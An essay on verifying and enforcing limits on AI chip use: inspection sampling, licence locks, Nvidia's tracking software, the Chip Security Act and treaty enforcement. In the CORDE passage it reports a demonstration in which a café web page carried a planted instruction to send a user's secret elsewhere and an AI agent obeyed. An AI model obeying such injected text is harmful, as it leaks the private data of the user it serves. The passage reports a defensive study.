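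Regulators could get both the records and physical access to the chips, but they would need enough staff. Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding any illegal run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. Regulators would need more inspectors if there were more chips, and fewer if the rules applied only to larger runs.

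That estimate treats all the world's chips as one pool. If inspectors treated each company separately, ten companies could share a forbidden run, and each would contribute so few chips that an inspection of one company would probably miss them. An international body could detect this more easily than ten separate regulators.

Rival states have the strongest motive to find a breach, but also a strong motive to steal the owner's secrets. Cankaya's design therefore lets the owner require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other. Intelligence agencies could work without the owner's consent, but other countries would have trouble checking the agencies' evidence.

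Insiders know the most, and they could report breaches through whistleblower programmes or be interviewed. Baker and colleagues say that both methods have precedents but that their effectiveness is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

The most promising arrangement would combine several of these monitors. Inspectors could use the chip maker's list, a rival state could choose which records the inspectors check, and insiders could suggest where to look.

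### How much a random sample can show

Inspectors don't have to read every record. The formula behind Chrome's spot checks and Shavit's chip inspections applies here too. If a fraction f of the records are bad, the chance that n random checks all find good records is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, inspectors need to check about 300 randomly chosen records if 1% are bad and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. When the fraction of bad records is small, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by that fraction.

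The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The choice is random.** The owner must commit to the records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose.
- **Every bad record fails its check.** If the check detects only half of them, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300.
- **The bad records are in the log.** Sampling the log can't reveal a job that never entered it or a data centre that nobody declared.
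- **The records are equally likely to be chosen.** If inspectors always choose ten neighbouring records together, those ten may tell them little more than one would.

The number of checks needed to find a breach depends on the share of records it affects. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100 chips and each adds a record every hour, making 72 million records in a 30-day month. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would account for about 7 million of those records, or nearly 10%. Checking 30 records at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one from the hidden run.

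A job that used 1,000 chips for one day would affect 24,000 records, and inspectors would need about 9,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting it. Such a job would be less than 1% of the size of the larger run. Missing it might not matter under a limit on large training runs, but it could matter a great deal under a ban on using AI for a cyberattack.

### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

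A sample can discourage cheating even if it misses some breaches. Cankaya and Shavit both assume that the owner is a "covert adversary", someone who will cheat only if they can still appear to obey the rules. Such an owner has to avoid being caught even once, while an attacker who doesn't care about discovery can fail many times and try again.

Cankaya uses the rule, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain. If a secret training run is worth $1 billion to a company and discovery would cost it $10 billion, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. The chance of detection also grows over time. If each month's inspection has a 50% chance of exposing an ongoing breach, the chance of escaping for six months is less than 2%.

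The argument depends on the owner fearing the penalty and estimating the risk correctly. It fails if a government is ready to leave the agreement openly or believes a secret run would give it a decisive advantage. Cankaya also warns that a cheat could practise on a copy of the inspection system and use only the methods that worked reliably there.

### Was it cheating or a malfunction?

Being caught matters much less to a cheat who can blame a technical fault. A record may not match its hash because the owner changed it, but a damaged storage drive or a cosmic ray can also cause a mismatch. Inspectors who excused every mismatch would let cheats escape, while treating every one as a breach could quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous evidence.

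The more records inspectors check, the more likely they are to find a bad one even if the owner is honest. Suppose an honest owner's equipment damages 0.1% of its records. Inspectors who check 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, the same as if the owner had falsified 0.1%. The formula gives only the chance of finding a bad record, so inspectors can't use it to determine why the record is bad.

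When a certificate log fails, browser makers don't have to determine whether its operator was dishonest or unlucky. They can stop accepting the log either way, and CAs can switch to another one. Governments can't replace a rival state whose chip log fails, so they would have to determine whether the failure was deliberate or an accident, such as a disk error.

Cankaya proposes testing the system before it goes into use, to find out which faults are common and what causes them. Inspectors could then compare the number of failures with the normal rate. If one record in 10,000 normally fails, 3,000 checks should find 0.3 failures on average. The chance of finding five would be about one in 60,000 if the faults were independent. But one faulty server could damage thousands of records at once, so a large cluster of failures wouldn't prove that the owner had cheated. A dishonest owner would also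 have a reason to use unreliable equipment during the tests, because a high normal rate would make later cheating harder to detect.

Both sides would therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after a failed check. Cankaya suggests that the owner reveal more in stages until investigators can tell whether the cause was technical or deliberate cheating. For example, the owner might first supply a backup copy, then hand over repair logs, and finally let inspectors examine the machine.

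The inspecting side could abuse the procedure too. In Cankaya's design, no result leaves the sealed computers unless they all agree, so a dishonest inspector could rig its computer to disagree. Each deliberate fault could leak one bit of secret information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the owner's model. The agreement would need to limit how many faults each side's equipment could cause before the other side could demand an investigation.

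## What could make chip owners keep an honest log?

Chip owners have a reason to keep an honest log if someone will withhold something they need when the log is missing or false. Browsers do this to certificate authorities by rejecting unlogged certificates. Nobody has the same power over AI chip owners. A lock inside the chip would come closest because it could act automatically, but no such lock is ready. Most of the pressure available today comes from Nvidia and the US government, which control the supply of new chips.

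| Who could refuse | What they would withhold | Automatic? | Cost of refusing | Could the owner do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers, for comparison | A working website | Yes | Low once most sites comply | Hardly ever |
| Whoever controls a lock in the chip | Further computing | Yes | High if honest users lose service | Only by breaking the lock or using older chips |
| Chipmakers and exporting governments | New chips, repairs and software | No | Lost sales | For some years |
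| Cloud providers | Rented chips | Partly | A lost customer | Yes, by renting elsewhere or buying chips |
| Regulators of a large market | Permission to sell a model | No | Local users lose the model | Yes, if the owner uses the model itself |
| Treaty partners | Their own restraint | No | The benefits of the treaty | Yes, if a secret lead is worth more |

### Chips that stop without a licence

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. A near-term method needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Most versions of a licence lock are still at the research stage.

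Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence from a regulator to run at full speed. When the licence expires, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying, but a government that wants to train a forbidden model would try much harder than those customers to get around the restriction.

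A more detailed design, by Petrie, gives the chip a usage allowance:

1. A small security circuit in the chip generates a random number.
2. The regulator signs that number along with a new allowance.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the circuit disables logic that the chip needs to calculate correctly.

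Petrie would spread thousands of these circuits across the chip, so an attacker couldn't defeat the lock by disabling one of them. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari considers that budget tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

The size of the allowance limits what an owner can do after breaking off contact. With a 30-day allowance, 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A seven-day allowance would cut this to about 6 × 10²⁴. But with a shorter allowance, a fault at the regulator would stop honest owners' work sooner.

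The lock could also require the chip to log its use. Before renewing its allowance, the chip would have to submit a signed entry and receive an inclusion proof and a tree head with enough witness signatures. An owner who stopped logging would then run out of computing time. The figures in the entry would still have to come from a meter that the owner couldn't alter. A guarantee processor, the separate computer that Petrie and Aarne propose placing beside the AI chip, could serve as both the lock and the meter.

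Ansari's ratings show how far off this is:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Licence checks using security features that chips already have | Near-term |
| Licence checks that can withstand a hostile state | Requires research and development |
| Usage allowances and off-switches | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processors | Requires research and development |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
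| Training runs that start only when several governments sign | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

The lock would be good enough if tampering cost more than compliance or left damage that inspectors could find. A company avoiding a reporting rule would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can make harder to exploit. A state laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be uneconomical. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture more serious, because it could affect a whole production run.

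### CORDE: log first, then act

A system called CORDE already makes software wait for a log before it acts. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe it as a way to protect people who give private information to AI agents. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware is meant to seal off from everyone else, including the company providing the service. But the agent sometimes has to send information out, for example to search the web. CORDE handles each message in three steps:

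1. The software records exactly what it wants to send, to whom and why.
2. A log service in a separate sealed environment adds the record and confirms that it has done so.
3. The software sends the message.

If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the message stays inside. The researchers tested this by making the log fail and checking that nothing went out.

They also ran 723 tasks on a single Nvidia H100, with and without the log. The average time was 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Each confirmation took about 43 milliseconds, and all 13,402 outgoing requests matched a record in the log.

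In another demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it, and the agent obeyed. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could find it in the log.

The delay would matter even less for a chip usage log. A chip that paused for 43 milliseconds once an hour would lose about 0.001% of its time. The test log could confirm 877 records a second, and a million chips each adding one entry an hour would produce about 278 a second.

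CORDE's guarantees depend on the hardware and firmware keeping the service provider out, and on the manufacturer vouching honestly for the sealed environment. Shiina and colleagues leave out attacks that infer secrets from timing, and they assume that the provider won't cheat in ways its users could notice. A government that can open its own chips, or is willing to break a treaty openly, may not meet these conditions.

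CORDE records user data leaving the system, not the computing done inside it, so it is not a usage log. A chip running CORDE could train a model for a year without adding an entry, as long as it sent no user data out. The provider also chooses whether to run CORDE and could run other software on the same chip. A chip log would need a lock that the owner couldn't replace and a rule for handling log failures. If too many of CORDE's log servers fail at once, the log may be unable to recover, and users can no longer verify their old records. For less serious faults, the rule could give engineers a few days to make repairs while the chips kept working.

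### Withholding new chips, repairs and software

Export controls are already in use, so governments could apply this kind of pressure much sooner. The US Commerce Department could make a usage log a condition of an export licence, and Nvidia could make it a condition of sale. Either could block an owner's next purchase if log entries were missing or false.

Refusing to sell more chips to owners that don't keep an honest log should work best on companies that are expanding, because owners keep the chips they have already bought. Without repairs or software updates, those chips would gradually become less reliable and less secure, but an owner with spare parts and its own engineers could probably run them for years. Refusing one buyer costs Nvidia little when others are waiting for the same chips, but the cost will rise if supply catches up with demand.

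Nvidia has begun to set such conditions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that companies renting out Nvidia's chips must name their customers, and the capacity each needs, before they receive the chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud providers must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

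On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the plan could cause delays for honest customers. But he said that if the software helped them get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

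The same pressure is weaker on buyers who are already cut off. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest reported quarter. Nvidia therefore has few advanced chips left to withhold from Chinese owners. They can also buy from smugglers or Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

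### What Nvidia's software records

Fleet Intelligence, best known for checking where chips are, also records some of what they do. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists measurements of how busy each chip is, how much power it draws, how heavily it uses its memory and what faults occur. A program on the owner's server sends these readings to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so owners can see what it collects.

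The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it the closest thing in use to a chip usage log. But Nvidia hasn't announced a public, tamper-evident record of the readings. It could publish a daily Merkle tree head of the readings, which would expose later changes but not readings that were false from the start.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, no list of covered chips and no penalty for refusing. Only the two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the signed reports that confirm a chip's identity. A well-equipped adversary might still be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

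One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The method can't tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is using the chip.

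### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress was close to making chip tracking compulsory in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling charges. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), carried by Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

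Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes his approval as the last one the bills needed before joining the defence package. The package had not become law as of 4 December.

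The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the draft Newsroom America describes, this could mean inspecting buildings, accepting a company's signed statement or exchanging signals with the chip. The version CSIS describes would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

None of this is a usage log, but the bill could allow for one. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version that would require location checks within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would have a year from the act's passage to study further measures, including "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. If Commerce found such measures appropriate, it could require them within two years of finishing the study.

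The other two bills would also give the government more control over supply. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. A similar rule for AI chips could make repairs conditional on keeping an honest log.

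The Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, Senator Warner's office announced in May (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). If it becomes law, it could help expose breaches that software can't detect.

### Refusing to rent out chips

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within minutes, and Ansari rates this as deployable now. Besides its billing records, a provider could use software that examines measurements such as power use and network traffic. Such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

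A customer could also split a job among several providers to stay below each one's limit. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, someone could divide that training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. A shared log might reveal the pattern if it linked all 58 jobs to the same customer, but false names or front companies would hide it.

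New US rules on remote access give providers a stronger reason to keep such records. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced chips. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. A log that named the customer for each chip would help a provider show that it was following the rules.

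Customers could refuse to rent from a provider that didn't keep a log, but most have little reason to, because a log doesn't make their jobs faster or cheaper. Governments and large companies could require logs in their contracts, much as they already require security audits. But a company that trains models on its own chips and rents none out would face no such pressure.

### Refusing to let a model be sold

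A developer that sells an AI model has to offer it to customers, just as a website has to show its certificate to browsers. Regulators could require evidence at that point, such as a certificate signed by guarantee processors showing that the log accounted for all the computing used to make the model.

The EU already has some of the powers needed to enforce an honest log. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act doesn't require a chip usage log, so lawmakers would have to add that requirement. Officials would also need to investigate before acting, and European businesses would lose access to any model that the Commission blocked.

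A developer could avoid the check by keeping its most powerful model private. It could use that model for its own research, or train a smaller model for sale on the larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller model's log could be accurate but leave out the work that went into the larger one. Regulators could ask where the training data came from, but they would need a reliable way to check the answer. If a developer published a model's weights, nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

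Regulators can therefore use market access to pressure companies that depend on sales. This does little to restrain a military laboratory or a company that values its model mainly for internal use.

### Answering a breach in kind

Governments that sign a treaty have no authority above them that can reject a bad log, as browsers can in Certificate Transparency. If one government exceeds a limit on training, the other can stop observing the limit too. This threat works only if the first government would rather both observe the limit than neither.

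Faster detection makes cheating less worthwhile. Suppose each side gains 3 points a year when both obey the treaty, 1 when neither does, and 5 when it cheats while the other obeys. Compared with obeying, a cheater gains 2 extra points a year until it is caught and loses 2 a year after the treaty collapses. A side that cheated undetected for a year would lose overall if the treaty would otherwise have lasted more than another year. If inspectors discovered the breach after three months, three months of open competition would cancel the gain.

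The threat is weaker if a short secret lead could give one country a lasting advantage, or if the evidence of a breach is unclear and the other government doesn't want to end a useful treaty.

A limited response would be easier to carry out. If one side trained a model with 10²⁶ operations beyond its allowance, the other could add the same amount to its own allowance. Both sides would then know the consequence of a breach, and neither would have to abandon the whole treaty to respond to one.

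Some proposals would make the refusal automatic by requiring several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Each government could then veto the others' projects, so the rules would have to cover a government that failed to reply or refused out of spite. Ansari found no prototype of such a system. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't shut down their reactors remotely.

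### Security risks and fears of a kill switch

Nvidia has opposed remote controls on its chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers would exploit such features and that a single built-in point of failure could endanger systems around the world. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument against mandatory location checks.

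The objection is much stronger against locks than against location checks, because measuring how quickly a chip replies doesn't require a way to switch it off. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of these checks would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Any added software can have flaws, but outside experts can examine published code, and owners can limit what the software can do.

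A licence lock is riskier because it must be able to stop the chip. If attackers took the licensing service offline, chips in compliant data centres would stop once their allowances ran out. Attackers who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences to anyone. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so nobody could replace it on chips already sold. Designers could include spare keys and require signatures from several organisations, but both would add complexity.

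China has treated even proposals for tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but in August Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20. An American tracking rule could therefore push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, which the United States can't track or license. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study that found that very strict export controls carry the same risk, because they can speed up a rival's chip development.

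### Privacy and concentrated power

Chip records can expose a company's customers and research plans. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a signal that reveals only a chip's rough location, but much less plausible for detailed readings of the chip's activity. Publishing only cryptographic commitments to those readings would hide them from the public, but not from a manufacturer that collects them.

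Commitments don't address the concern about power. Whoever controls a remote lock could use it against political opponents, competitors or a country in an unrelated dispute. Large AI companies might also influence the rules to keep smaller ones out. Browser makers have great power over CAs too, but if browsers stop trusting a website's CA, the site can usually get a certificate from another within a day, whereas a country whose chips stopped working might need years to replace them.

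Petrie and Aarne suggest that all or most of a group of governments should have to approve disabling the chips remotely, so that no single country could do it alone. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and considers the objection to remote disabling mainly political.

A lock that depended on a log would leave less to political judgment than one that needed a government licence. The lock could accept a receipt from any of several log operators in different countries, and rules could require those operators to accept every correctly signed entry. A government would then find it harder to shut down the chips of an owner it disliked, as long as the owner kept logging. But the lock also couldn't stop a forbidden training run that the owner logged honestly, so someone would still need to read the entries and decide what to do.

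### Could the requirement grow in stages?

Chrome began with a small group of certificates and a mild penalty, and rejected all new unlogged certificates only after most CAs could comply. Governments and chipmakers could do something similar:

| Stage | What owners would do | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm each new chip's identity and location | Slower approval for new orders |
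| 2 | Log hashes of usage records, with no penalty for honest faults | Loss of partner status or government contracts |
| 3 | Log signed readings from a protected meter | No new chips, repairs or updates |
| 4 | Use chips that need a log receipt | The chip slows down or stops |

Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act could provide the first stage. The second stage would need little new hardware. It would show how often honest owners' records fail before anyone has to decide what to punish. The last two stages depend on equipment that doesn't yet exist in a secure form.

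Rewards could help at the beginning. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could worry less about smuggling. Companies would then gain something by complying, as certificate authorities did when logging let them keep the green company name in Chrome.

If the Chip Security Act passed at the end of 2026 with the timetable PolicyRisk describes, location checks would begin around mid-2027, and rules on checking what chips compute could follow by the end of 2029. Ansari cites longer development times, under which work on secure locks that began now would produce widespread protection between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

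Old chips make the transition harder than it was for Chrome, because chips don't expire, whereas all certificates from before Chrome's deadline had expired within 39 months. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up only about 6% of the total after four years, but they could still be used to exceed a fixed limit such as 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations a year, which is 80 times that limit.

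Governments could offer owners newer chips in exchange for old ones, or require inspections wherever unlocked chips remained in use, but both need the owner's cooperation. The exporters' bargaining power depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. If Chinese factories can supply enough good chips before the later stages begin, owners in China could refuse a log and keep expanding, unless the Chinese government wanted the log.
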